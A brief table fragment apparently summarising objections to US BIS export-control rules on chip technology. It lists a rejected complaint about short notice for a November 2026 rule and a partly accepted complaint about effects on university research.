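| BIS gives companies too little warning and consultation | Rejected | November 2026 rule, in force on the day of publication |
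| Controls on chip technology hold back university research | Partly accepted | Exemptions for published research and some deemed exports |
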